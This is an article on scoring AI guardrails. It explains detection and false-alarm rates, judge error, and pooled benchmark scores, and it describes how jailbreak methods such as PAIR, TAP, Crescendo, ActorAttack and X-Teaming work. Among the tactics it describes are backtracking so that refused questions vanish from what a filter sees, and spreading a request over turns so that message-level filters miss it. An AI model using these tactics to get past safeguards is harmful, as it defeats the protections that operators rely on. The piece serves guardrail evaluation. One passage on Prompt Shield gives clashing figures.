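# Combining single-turn and adaptive multi-turn attacks in one guardrail score

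## Guardrails and how they are scored

A guardrail is a filter that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The target model is the model that the filter protects and an attacker wants to misuse. Dozens of guardrails are available, from small free classifiers to large chat models instructed to act as filters, and anyone choosing among them relies heavily on published test scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI products, points out that there is no common standard for producing those scores.

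The model card for GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, a guardrail released in January 2026, opens with a score of 96.3%. The figure comes from the company's own leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, which combines single prompts, Crescendo conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate over several messages, and TAP, an automated attacker that rewrites its prompts based on the model's responses. Neither the card nor the leaderboard gives separate figures for the three attack types. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the guardrail does about equally well on all of them, or stops nearly all single prompts but lets many conversations through.

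*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, reports a similar overall score but also gives the results for each attack. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the target model, its guardrail detected 94.0% of attacks overall. It caught every prompt built on AIM, a fixed role-play template, and 70.0% of those from PAIR, an automated attacker that keeps revising a prompt until it works.

### Where a guardrail sits

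Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to comply anyway. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails as an extra layer of protection on top of this training. Refusals and guardrail blocks can look alike to a user, since both end in some version of "I can't help with that". But the target model writes a refusal after processing the request, whereas an input guardrail blocks the prompt before it reaches the model, and the user gets a canned message.

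*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the full pipeline as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). An input filter checks the prompt P before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's response before anyone sees it. The output filter matters when the prompt disguises the request. CodeChameleon, one of the attacks tested in the paper, hides the request inside a programming task. When it was used against GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the responses.

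A guardrail can also read the whole conversation, but *Conf-Guard* (2026), which proposes one that does, reports that most classifiers cannot use earlier messages when they classify the latest one. Testers therefore run a guardrail that reads only single messages on every message, and need a rule for combining the verdicts into one. *SafeDream* (2026) counts a conversation as caught at the first message the guardrail flags.

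If one flag ends the conversation, a single false alarm is enough to end a harmless one. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, each independently of the others. Over twenty harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. The false-alarm rate per message is therefore different from the rate per conversation, even when both have the same name.

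### Detection, false alarms and attack success

Three rates do most of the work in this field:

- Detection rate = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- False-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- Attack success rate (ASR) = attempts that got the harmful result ÷ all attempts

Xin and colleagues publish results that show how the first and the last fit together. They took DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and aimed it at Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each prompt they recorded whether Llama Guard, Meta's open guardrail, flagged it, and whether the attack worked on the model with no filter in the way. Per 100 attempts:

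| | Attack works on the bare model | Attack fails on the bare model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt flagged | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Prompt not flagged | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The detection rate is 66%, although the paper's main results table lists 58% for the same pairing. The attack success rate (ASR) is 67% without the guardrail and 15% with it, because only 15 attempts both get past the guardrail and succeed against the model.

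The table has no false-positive rate because every prompt in it is an attack. Measuring that rate requires a separate set of harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%.

GuardionAI's 96.3% is an F1 score rather than any of these three. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate (also called recall) and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision, and therefore F1, depends on how many harmful items the tester includes. For example, a guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred is harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic, its F1 is 0.48.

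A careful buyer should conclude from the entry for Microsoft's Prompt Shield that a detection rate I work back from the F1 can't be trusted, even though the model card seems to allow the calculation by giving a miss rate of 2.5%.

The entry for Microsoft's Prompt Shield gives buyers reason to doubt its stated miss rate, which is 8.9% on the card but 72.1% on the leaderboard. Both list an F1 of 43.0% alongside the figures 93.5% and 27.9%. The leaderboard labels those two figures precision and recall, which give that F1, while the card labels them "English" and "Multilingual".

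### The decision threshold

Most guardrails compute a score for how harmful a text looks, then compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule for blocking a prompt as s(P) > τ, where s(P) is the score of prompt P and τ is the threshold. GuardionAI's sample code sets the threshold at 0.5.

Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail flag more inputs, so its detection rate and false-positive rate each rise or stay level. The security vendor NeuralTrust publishes results for its jailbreak detector at two thresholds. At 0.95, the detector catches 91.2% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. At 0.85, it catches 92.0%, and the published precision implies a false-positive rate of about 2.3%.

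A perfect detection rate is worthless if the guardrail also flags every harmless request. Xin and colleagues tested several guardrails on plainly worded harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics. Meta's PromptGuard flagged every request in both sets. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, detected 99% of the harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 14%, while Llama Guard detected 96% with a false-positive rate of 6%. Those figures don't show whether o3 is the better detector or just flags requests more readily.

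To compare guardrails fairly, a tester sets each one's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of the same harmless prompts, say 1%, and then compares how many attacks each one detects. The prompts have to be the same because some are much easier to recognize as harmless than others. This method doesn't work for every guardrail. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2025) lists the flagging rule for each product it assessed, and several return only a label, so the tester has no threshold to adjust.

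GuardionAI's leaderboard compares guardrails at different false-positive rates. An earlier version of ModernGuard detects 84.6% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 16.3%, while Prompt Shield detects 27.9% with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. Much of the gap in detection may be real, but the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the difference in false-positive rates.

Adding a guardrail can catch more attacks but also block many more harmless prompts. Zizzo and colleagues measured how often the chat model Vicuna-13b refused malicious prompts, then added an input check modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Detection rose from 64% to 85%. From their precision figures and the size of their test set, we can estimate that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 5% to about 36%.

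### Flagging a prompt and stopping an attack

A tester can run a guardrail alone and check whether it flagged the text, or run it together with the target model and check whether the attacker got the harmful result. In the second kind of test, Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes both the input and output filters and produces a response that meets the attacker's goal.

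A missed prompt often fails that standard. The target model may refuse, misunderstand a heavily disguised request, or give a useless answer. In the table above, 19 of the 34 prompts that Llama Guard missed did not work on Mistral-7B. The gap between missed prompts and successful attacks is wider for a model that refuses more. DrAttack succeeded in 14% of attempts on Llama-2-7B with no filter present, yet 40% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter at both stages. Treating that 40% as a success rate would overstate DrAttack's success nearly threefold.

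There is still a good case for testing the guardrail alone. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 such systems, argue that a guardrail should block anything potentially dangerous and has no business sorting jailbreaks that work from jailbreaks that don't. An attack that fails on today's target model may work on its replacement. They also warn against borrowing prompts that an attacker has optimised against one particular model, because the guardrail's score then partly reflects that model's weaknesses. For a buyer comparing filters this seems right to me only up to a point

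: someone deploying a filter around a known model also needs to know how often attackers get what they came for.

Presenting the two kinds of test side by side as if they were one is misleading. LatticeFlow AI reports that the model Qwen 3 32B rejected about 25% of attacks without a guardrail and about 99% with one. It labels both figures "system safety", but they measure different things. The first is how often the model resisted attacks that tried to make it say "access granted" without the secret code. For the second, the testers gave the attack prompts to the guardrail alone and counted how many it flagged.

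### Who decides that an attack worked

Measuring attack success requires judging the model's response. Human experts are slow and expensive, so most studies use a judge model, which is a classifier or chat model that reads the request and the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. Xin and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge.

Judges make different mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier found 97.4% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of the successes it reported were false. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms but found between 6% and 65% of the real successes. The same responses would therefore give very different attack success rates depending on the judge.

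Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six. The best, JADES, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The developers of JADES also built that dataset, but JADES ranked first on a second dataset too. The human labels are also open to dispute. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator reviewed 618 responses, most of them chosen because the automated grader had struggled with them, and counted 494 breaches where the grader had counted 402.

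These errors make a guardrail look weaker than it is against attacks that rarely succeed and stronger than it is against attacks that often succeed. If a is the true attack success rate, m the share of real successes that the judge misses and f the share of failures it counts as successes, the measured rate is (1 − m)a + f(1 − a). *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports m = 23.6% and f = 2.3% for its automated judging, based on 600 human-labelled responses. With those values, an attack with a true success rate of 1% has a measured rate of 3%, and one with a true rate of 50% has a measured rate of 39%.

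The errors also vary by subject. The same judging setup missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so two attack methods that work equally often can get different scores just because one was tried on more biology questions.

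## Turns and adaptation are two different things

GuardionAI's 96.3% mixes single prompts with attacks by TAP and Crescendo. It is tempting to sort such a mixture into static single-turn attacks and adaptive multi-turn ones, but TAP fits neither group. It rewrites its prompts in response to the target model, yet every prompt it sends is a complete attack in one message. How many turns an attack takes and whether it adapts are separate matters, and they combine in four ways:

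| | One message | Several messages in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Plain harmful requests; templates such as AIM | Recorded human conversations (the MHJ dataset); scripted conversations |
| Adaptive | PAIR, TAP | Crescendo, GOAT, X-Teaming |

The table classifies attacks by turns and adaptation. An attack is multi-turn if the target model still has the attacker's earlier messages in its context when it answers the latest one. It is adaptive if different replies from the system would have changed what the attacker sent.

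Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) formalize both turns and adaptation in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t and the target model M returns a response r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where H_{t−1} is the history of earlier messages and responses. In a single-turn attack that history is empty. An "offline" attacker writes the whole sequence q_1, …, q_T before the conversation starts, while an "online" attacker writes each q_t after reading H_{t−1}. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms.

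The top-left and bottom-right cells differ in both the number of turns and whether the attacker adapts. Suppose a guardrail detects 95% of fixed prompts and 60% of Crescendo conversations. The drop could come from spreading the request over several messages, from the attacker's adjustments, or from both. The remedies differ, since a filter that reads whole conversations might fix the first problem but not the second. Results from the other two cells would help separate the two causes.

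### Fixed prompts and recorded conversations

The simplest static attack is a template, a block of text with a slot for the harmful request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten of the most popular templates from a public website. On average, a template worked for 56% of objectives on Vicuna, an open model, but for 3% on GPT-4 and none on two versions of Claude. Templates take little effort to use, and they let evaluators test every guardrail in a comparison on the same items. But they can become less effective over time. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, note that input filters can block such prompts effectively once someone has discovered them.

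Static attacks can also run over several messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers (people who probe AI systems for weaknesses) attack specially hardened models through a chat window. For most objectives, each person had up to 30 minutes and unlimited turns, and up to three people tried in succession. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the results. The successful attacks became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about five prompts per conversation.

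The red teamers who wrote the messages in MHJ adapted them to the replies they received, but a tester who replays those messages sends each one unchanged, whatever the new system replies. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman et al., 2024) accordingly classes MHJ as a static dataset.

Replaying a conversation is harder than replaying a prompt. Li and colleagues deleted the models' replies before publishing MHJ, so a tester has to decide how to handle the missing replies. The tester can send the human messages to a live model to get new ones, but a follow-up question may then refer to something the new model never mentioned. The tester can also give only the human messages to the guardrail, but then the guardrail doesn't see the harmful text that the original model produced. Detection rates from two benchmarks that use MHJ should not be compared if the benchmarks handle the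 missing replies differently.

Russinovich and colleagues see the same difficulty in building any dataset of adaptive conversations, since each turn depends on the particular model's last response. They recommend running the attacker live instead, which solves the problem of broken follow-ups but gives every system a different test.

### Attackers that refine a single prompt

PAIR, the method that Chao and colleagues introduced, pits one language model against another. The attacker model starts with an objective and instructions to pursue it through, for example, role play or an appeal to authority. It then repeats a short loop:

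1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, along with a note on how it improves on earlier ones.
2. The target model answers that prompt with no memory of previous attempts.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer achieves the objective.
4. If it does, PAIR stops and returns the prompt. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go into the attacker's history, and the loop starts again.

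The attacker therefore has one long conversation, but the target receives each prompt in a new chat. PAIR counts as single-turn for this reason, even though the attacker sends many prompts. An input guardrail in front of the target checks one complete prompt at a time and cannot connect the seventeenth attempt with the sixteenth unless the operator tracks users across conversations.

PAIR also adapts less than its description suggests. By default, it runs 30 separate streams of at most three prompts each. The attacker writes the first prompt in each stream before receiving any answer in that stream, so 30 of the 90 prompts in a full run involve no adaptation. Much of the method's strength may come from trying many different openings.

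*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which builds on PAIR. The attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer pursue the objective. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten best prompts, with their histories, and branches again, for up to ten rounds.

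Branching and the off-topic check both make TAP more effective. Against GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP succeeded on 84% of objectives with an average of 22.5 queries. A version without branching succeeded on 48%, even though it could start over 40 times. A version without the off-topic check succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. The check also means that a guardrail receives only prompts that another model has already judged to be on topic.

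### Attackers that steer a live conversation

In a Crescendo attack, the attacker starts by asking a harmless general question about the subject. Each later message builds on something in the model's reply and goes slightly further, until the replies add up to the harmful result. People can do this by hand, and Russinovich and colleagues also automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker.

At each turn, the automated attacker receives a description of the technique with examples of past successes, a log of its own questions, summaries of the replies, and a judge's estimate of how close the conversation has come to the attack's goal. It uses these to write the next question. A separate model checks whether the target refused or a content filter was triggered. If either happened, the program deletes the question from the conversation that the target reads but keeps it in the attacker's log, and the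 attacker tries another wording. The attacker can backtrack this way up to ten times, and the conversation is limited to ten rounds.

Backtracking removes every refused question from the transcript, so a filter that reads only the current transcript gets a smooth conversation. If the filter keeps its own log of everything the user submitted, that log could contain ten failed attempts, which would be a strong hint of an attack even without other evidence.

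GOAT, developed at Meta, gives the attacker more freedom. Pavlova and colleagues describe seven known jailbreak techniques in the attacker model's instructions and let the model choose and combine them. Before each message, the attacker model writes down what it observed in the last reply, how the conversation is progressing, and which technique to use next. The target receives only the message that follows. Refused messages stay in the conversation, so a guardrail that reads the transcript can use them. GOAT also uses no judge during the conversation. It runs to its limit of five turns, and a judge then checks whether any reply was harmful.

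*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ActorAttack, now called ActorBreaker, which prepares nearly everything in advance. The attacker model first lists people, books, organisations and other "actors" with some connection to the objective. It picks one and outlines a path from that actor to the harmful result. It then writes the questions one by one, inventing the reply it expects to each before writing the next. This "self-talk" produces a complete script without any contact with the target. Ren, Li and colleagues assume that models trained on similar data will give similar answers.

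An optional last step repairs the script during the attack. If the target says it doesn't know the answer, ActorAttack drops the conversation and starts a new one. If the target refuses, the attacker rewrites the question without the words that seem to have caused the refusal.

X-Teaming combines advance planning with constant correction. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divide the work among four roles, each played by a language model:

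- The planner writes several plans per objective, each with a persona, a setting and a route from neutral topics to the harmful request.
- The attacker writes each message from the plan, the conversation so far and the scores of earlier replies.
- The verifier scores every reply from 1, a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 5, full compliance.
- The optimiser rewrites the attacker's message if the score has fallen since the previous turn, up to four times.

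If the score doesn't fall, the conversation moves to the next stage of the plan. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it. The attack ends when the score reaches 5 or the conversation reaches the limit, which was seven turns in the main tests.

### The original success rates

The following results come from the papers that introduced these attacks. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would fare.

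| Attack | Target model | Share of objectives achieved | Limit per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 48% | 90 prompts |
| TAP | GPT-4 | 90% | 10 rounds of up to 40 prompts |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 | 98% | 10 conversations of up to 10 rounds |
| GOAT | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 10 conversations of up to 5 turns |
| ActorAttack | GPT-4o | 84.5% | 3 conversations of up to 5 messages |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 94.3% | 10 plans of up to 7 turns |

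The table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different objectives, judges and versions of GPT-4, and the limits in the last column differ widely. For example, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 is 48% in the paper by Chao and colleagues and 60% in the one by Mehrotra and colleagues. Russinovich and colleagues ran PAIR ten times per objective, and it worked in 40% of runs on average but at least once for 76% of objectives.

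X-Teaming's success rate also depends heavily on effort. Against a version of Llama 3 trained to resist multi-turn attacks, it rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty. The often-quoted 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fifty plans and ten turns. When Zhang and colleagues held turns, retries and plans equal in *MT-JailBench*, the ranking of the attacks changed, and using a different judge changed it again.

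A judge's verdicts deserve extra suspicion when the judge also guides the attack. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o scores each reply, the attacker tries to raise that score, and a top score counts as success. Some of the wins may be conversations that earned a top score without producing anything dangerous. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with an independent classifier's 84.5% of the time, which does not rule this out. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar concern about automated Crescendo. The scoring model counted 54.2% of attacks on one hardened model as successes, but its verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition, so they carried out five attacks by hand to check.

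### Adapting to the model and adapting to the guardrail

All six loops adapt to the system they attack. In most of these experiments, that system was a target model with no separate guardrail, so the resulting prompts are adapted only to the model's refusals. If a tester then runs those prompts against a guardrail, the guardrail faces a static attack, even though the dataset is labeled "PAIR" or "TAP".

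The alternative is to put the guardrail in place first and run the loop against the combined system. Mehrotra and colleagues did this with TAP and Llama Guard. Whenever Llama Guard classified an exchange as unsafe, the attacker received a canned refusal and revised its prompt. TAP still succeeded on 84% of objectives against GPT-4, compared with 90% without the filter. Crescendo's automated version also suits this setting, since it responds to a triggered filter much as it does to a refusal, by trying another wording.

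*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which an attacker is adaptive only if it changes its strategy to counter the design of the defence and has ample resources to do so. Running TAP off the shelf doesn't qualify, even with the guardrail in the loop. An adaptive attacker in this sense would first learn how the filter works, for example that it reads only the latest message, and then build or tune an attack to exploit that.

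So "adaptive" can mean that the attacker revised its text against an unprotected model, against the protected system, or with a method designed to beat the specific guardrail. A score that includes TAP and Crescendo, as GuardionAI's does, means something different in each case. Reusing finished prompts makes products easier to compare, because all of them face identical items. But it measures how well a guardrail recognises attacks developed against another target, which is easier than stopping someone who keeps trying to get past it.

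### Hard cases

The definitions need to settle awkward cases, such as PAIR or TAP prompts that a tester has saved to a file and sends to another system. This attack is static because the text no longer depends on the replies.

Replaying saved prompts removes an attack's ability to adapt, which can make a system look far safer than it would be against the same method run live. TAP had succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 42 of 50 objectives, and Mehrotra and colleagues tried the winning prompts on other models. On Claude 3 Opus, 6 of the 42 worked, whereas a live TAP run succeeded on 30 of the 50 objectives. The gap was much smaller on GPT-4o, where the saved prompts succeeded on 34 objectives and the live attack on 47. Part of the difference on Claude comes from effort, because the live run sent an average of 116 queries per objective and the replay had one saved prompt for each.

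Sending one unchanged prompt many times is also static. The attacker uses the replies to decide when to stop, but never to change the text. This attack can still be powerful because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If a prompt has a 5% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in fifty tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

However, repeating a prompt does little against an input guardrail, because a classifier with a fixed threshold normally classifies the same text the same way every time. An attacker can resend a prompt that passes until the target model complies, so extra tries raise the attack success rate without changing the detection rate.

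Restarting an adaptive attack combines adaptation with independent repetition. Each Crescendo conversation adapts, but the ten runs in the original experiment were independent. Against GPT-4, the average success rate was 56.2% for a single run and 98% when success in any of the ten runs counted. GOAT's headline rates likewise count an objective as achieved if any of ten conversations worked. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang et al.) found that drawing repeatedly from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of generating varied strategies. The number of attempts therefore needs to be reported alongside the label "adaptive", because the label alone doesn't show how much of an attack's success came from repeated attempts.

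A scripted conversation with no feedback belongs in the static multi-turn cell. ActorAttack without its repair step is the clearest example. The attacker's messages are the same for every target, but each model generates its own replies, so two guardrails protecting different models would receive different conversations.

Adding the repair step makes ActorAttack adaptive, since a refusal now changes what the attacker sends. But most of the attack's success comes from the script. Across five models, Ren and colleagues measured an average success rate of 72.7% without repair and 81.2% with it. The gain was 4 percentage points on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the target never refuses or replies that it doesn't know, the conversation follows the script and the repair step is never used. Publishing both figures, as Ren and colleagues do, is more informative than debating which cell the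 method belongs in.

### Reading one message or the whole session

The number of turns in an attack matters because guardrails differ in how much of a conversation they assess. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, distinguishes filters that assess a single prompt or response from "session-level" filters that take the conversation history into account.

Suppose a message-level filter has a threshold of 0.5 and an attacker's five messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The filter flags none of them, and it wouldn't flag fifty more like them, because it scores each message separately. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch this conversation, but it would also flag every harmless question that scores 0.4.

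The decisive message in a multi-turn attack sometimes has no harmful content. Russinovich and colleagues analyzed a three-message Crescendo attack that gets Llama 2 to use a swear word. The last message refers to the word only by a pronoun. With the full conversation before it, the model was 99.9% likely to comply, judging by how its answer began. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with a thinly veiled form of the word, the likelihood fell below 1%. The experiment tested the model's own refusals, but a filter that read only the last message would also find nothing harmful in it.

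Scores from a real guardrail also support this. When Ren and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 rate the messages from several attacks, it gave ActorAttack's messages a much lower probability of being unsafe than the plain harmful requests behind them. *SoK* (2026), a study of how multi-turn attacks organise harmful intent, found that removing the chain of reasoning between ActorAttack's questions substantially reduced its success on every target. Much of the attack is in the sequence of messages, which is lost when a filter checks each message separately.

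A low score can mean that an attack has drifted away from its harmful objective rather than being well hidden. Ren and colleagues give this explanation for another method, Chain of Attack. Its messages scored even lower than ActorAttack's in later turns, but it succeeded less often. Counting those messages as misses would penalize the guardrail for passing text that had become harmless.

Checking the model's responses as well closes part of the gap. In manual Crescendo tests on Google's Gemini, an output filter intervened on two of ten tasks after the model had complied. An attacker can get around such a filter by collecting the result in pieces, none of which looks serious on its own.

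A session-level filter scores the conversation so far. *Conf-Guard*, introduced in the previous section, updates its score after every turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. It can either wait for the model's reply and withhold it if the conversation has turned harmful, or decide before the model answers, using the new message and all earlier turns. Deciding early avoids generating replies that would be withheld, but the filter has to classify the request without seeing the reply.

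The method calibrates its threshold on entire conversations. The developer collects n malicious conversations and marks the point in each by which the guardrail must step in. The threshold is the least strict one at which the guardrail stops a share of at least γ(n + 1)/n in time, where γ is the desired level of protection. With 100 conversations and γ = 90%, the guardrail has to stop at least 91. New attacks then have at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time, provided they come from the same mix as the calibration set. This guarantee holds even if attackers adapt freely within a conversation, but not if a new kind of attack spreads after calibration. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a filter that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

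If the classifier behind *Conf-Guard* rates only the current turn, the system may check every message and still miss how they are connected. A buyer should ask whether earlier messages affect the score of the latest one.

Even a filter that reads the full history gains nothing against PAIR or TAP, because each of their attempts opens a new conversation with no earlier messages. To recognise that the last sixty conversations were all attempts at the same objective, a defender would have to monitor the user's account.

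## How a pooled score is computed and what it can hide

A test that mixes fixed prompts with Crescendo conversations produces results in different units. The guardrail has one chance to flag a fixed prompt, but up to ten chances to flag a ten-turn conversation. Before averaging the results, the tester has to decide what counts as one item and how much weight to give each group of items, and either decision can change which guardrail scores higher.

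### Prompts, turns, conversations and objectives

A detection rate can have any of four denominators:

- Per prompt, it is the share of standalone attack messages that the guardrail flags.
- Per turn, it is the share of the attacker's messages within conversations that the guardrail flags.
- Per conversation, it is the share of attack conversations in which the guardrail flags at least one turn.
- Per objective, it is the share of harmful results for which the guardrail stops every attempt.

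If a guardrail flags each turn with probability p, independently of the other turns, the chance that it flags at least one of n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A guardrail that flags 20% of turns would then flag at least one turn in 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, of eight-turn attacks. A vendor could truthfully publish either 20% or 83% as the detection rate.

The chances of a false alarm and of a successful attack grow with repetition in the same way. A false-positive rate of 1% per turn causes at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, and an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. A defence that stops 95% of attempts would therefore stop an attacker who tries up to twenty times on only 36% of objectives.

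These figures assume that the filter's chance of catching one turn doesn't depend on whether it caught the others, which is rarely true. The turns of one conversation share a subject and a style, so a filter that misses the early ones will probably miss later ones too. At one extreme, it flags every turn in one conversation out of five and nothing in the other four, so it catches 20% of turns and 20% of conversations. At the other, it flags one or two turns in every conversation and so catches every conversation. A 20% rate per turn is compatible with any rate from 20% to 100% per conversation, so testers need to measure the per-conversation rate directly.

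Repeated attempts on the same objective are not independent either, because some objectives were much harder for PAIR than others. PAIR's runs succeeded 40% of the time on average. If its ten runs on each objective had been independent, each with a 40% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded for 99.4% of objectives. Russinovich and colleagues measured 76%.

The choice of unit also determines how much weight conversations get in a combined total. If pooled with 5,000 fixed prompts, the 537 conversations in MHJ would make up 10% of the items when each conversation counts once and 37% when each of their 2,912 messages does.

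A benchmark can contain thousands of attacks built from only a few requests. *BELLS-O*, by Waibl and colleagues, includes 8,233 attacks made with the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET), which layers attack techniques, and all of them start from the same ten harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate a design effect of about 53, so the measured detection rate is about as uncertain as one from 155 independent prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 94.8% of these attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.1% to 99.6%. Treating the prompts as independent would have given an interval of about half a percentage point on either side.

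Some items have no result. Waibl and colleagues asked general chat models for a one-word verdict, but gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave no usable verdict on 1,294 of the 5,507 attacks in the researchers' own jailbreak set. The researchers excluded those attacks and reported a detection rate of 70.0%. The rate would be about 54% if those attacks counted as misses and about 77% if they counted as blocks.

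### Item counts, equal weights and composites

Most pooled scores have the form

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

where d_k is the detection rate on group k and the weights w_k add up to 1. A group can be an attack method, a family of methods or a dataset.

Pooling by item count weights each group by its share of the test, w_k = n_k / N. Dividing the number of detected items by the total number of items gives the same result, so a tester can use these weights without stating them. The *GuardBench Leaderboard*, which compares guardrail models, has a dataset of more than 30,000 English prompts from multiple sources. A detection rate over the whole dataset weights each source by the number of prompts it supplied.

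*HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports weighting each family of test cases by its share of the benchmark's 328 cases. Some systems cannot run every case, so for direct comparisons the benchmark recomputes the rate within each family on a restricted set of cases and keeps the original family weights. Otherwise, a system that failed to run many of the hard cases could score better just because the mix of cases changed.

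Equal weighting gives each of K groups a weight of 1/K, whatever its size. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the headline score is the plain average of F1 on three datasets with 1,699, 5,083 and 450 prompts. Weighting by prompt count would give the largest dataset, ToxicChat, 70% of the weight and the smallest, XSTest, 6%. Artificial Analysis chose equal weights to keep ToxicChat from dominating the score. As a result, one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

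However, equal weights don't put the datasets on the same scale, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items, which is roughly 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of about 0.86 on ToxicChat and 0.96 on XSTest.

Composite scores combine detection with other measures, usually false positives and sometimes speed. The BELLS score, discussed below, is a weighted sum that includes the share of harmless prompts not flagged. Other composites multiply their components, which changes how much one weak component can lower the score.

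### The most a failure can cost

When the score is a weighted sum of detection rates, a group with weight w can change it by at most w. An attack method that makes up 5% of the test can therefore lower the score by at most 5 points, even if the guardrail's detection rate on that method falls from 100% to zero.

The same relation shows how much a buyer can infer from a published score. The score's total shortfall, 1 − S, is the sum of the shortfalls of all groups, each multiplied by its weight. No single group can account for more than the total, so

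d_k ≥ 1 − (1 − S) / w_k

For a pooled detection rate of 96%, this gives:

| Weight of the attack method | Lowest detection rate compatible with a score of 96% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 4% or less | 0% |

A pooled score of 96% guarantees good performance against an attack method that makes up half of the test, but a guardrail could get the same score while failing every attack from a method that makes up 4%. Without the weights, a buyer can't tell how much the score guarantees about any one method.

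A similar calculation works for the 96.3% F1 score that GuardionAI advertises, although F1 is not a weighted sum. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so an F1 of 96.3% requires a recall of at least 0.963 / (2 − 0.963), or 92.9%. If GuardionAI computed the score over one pooled set, ModernGuard-1 may have missed up to 7.1% of the harmful items. Those misses could be spread evenly, or they could include every Crescendo conversation if such conversations made up no more than 7.1% of the harmful items.

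In a benchmark with many parts, each part has little influence on the pooled score. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 86% and 85% for the company's four best guardrails across the 40 datasets in GuardBench. Models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. If the 40 datasets count equally, failing one completely lowers a guardrail's score by at most 2.5 points, which is less than IBM's lead.

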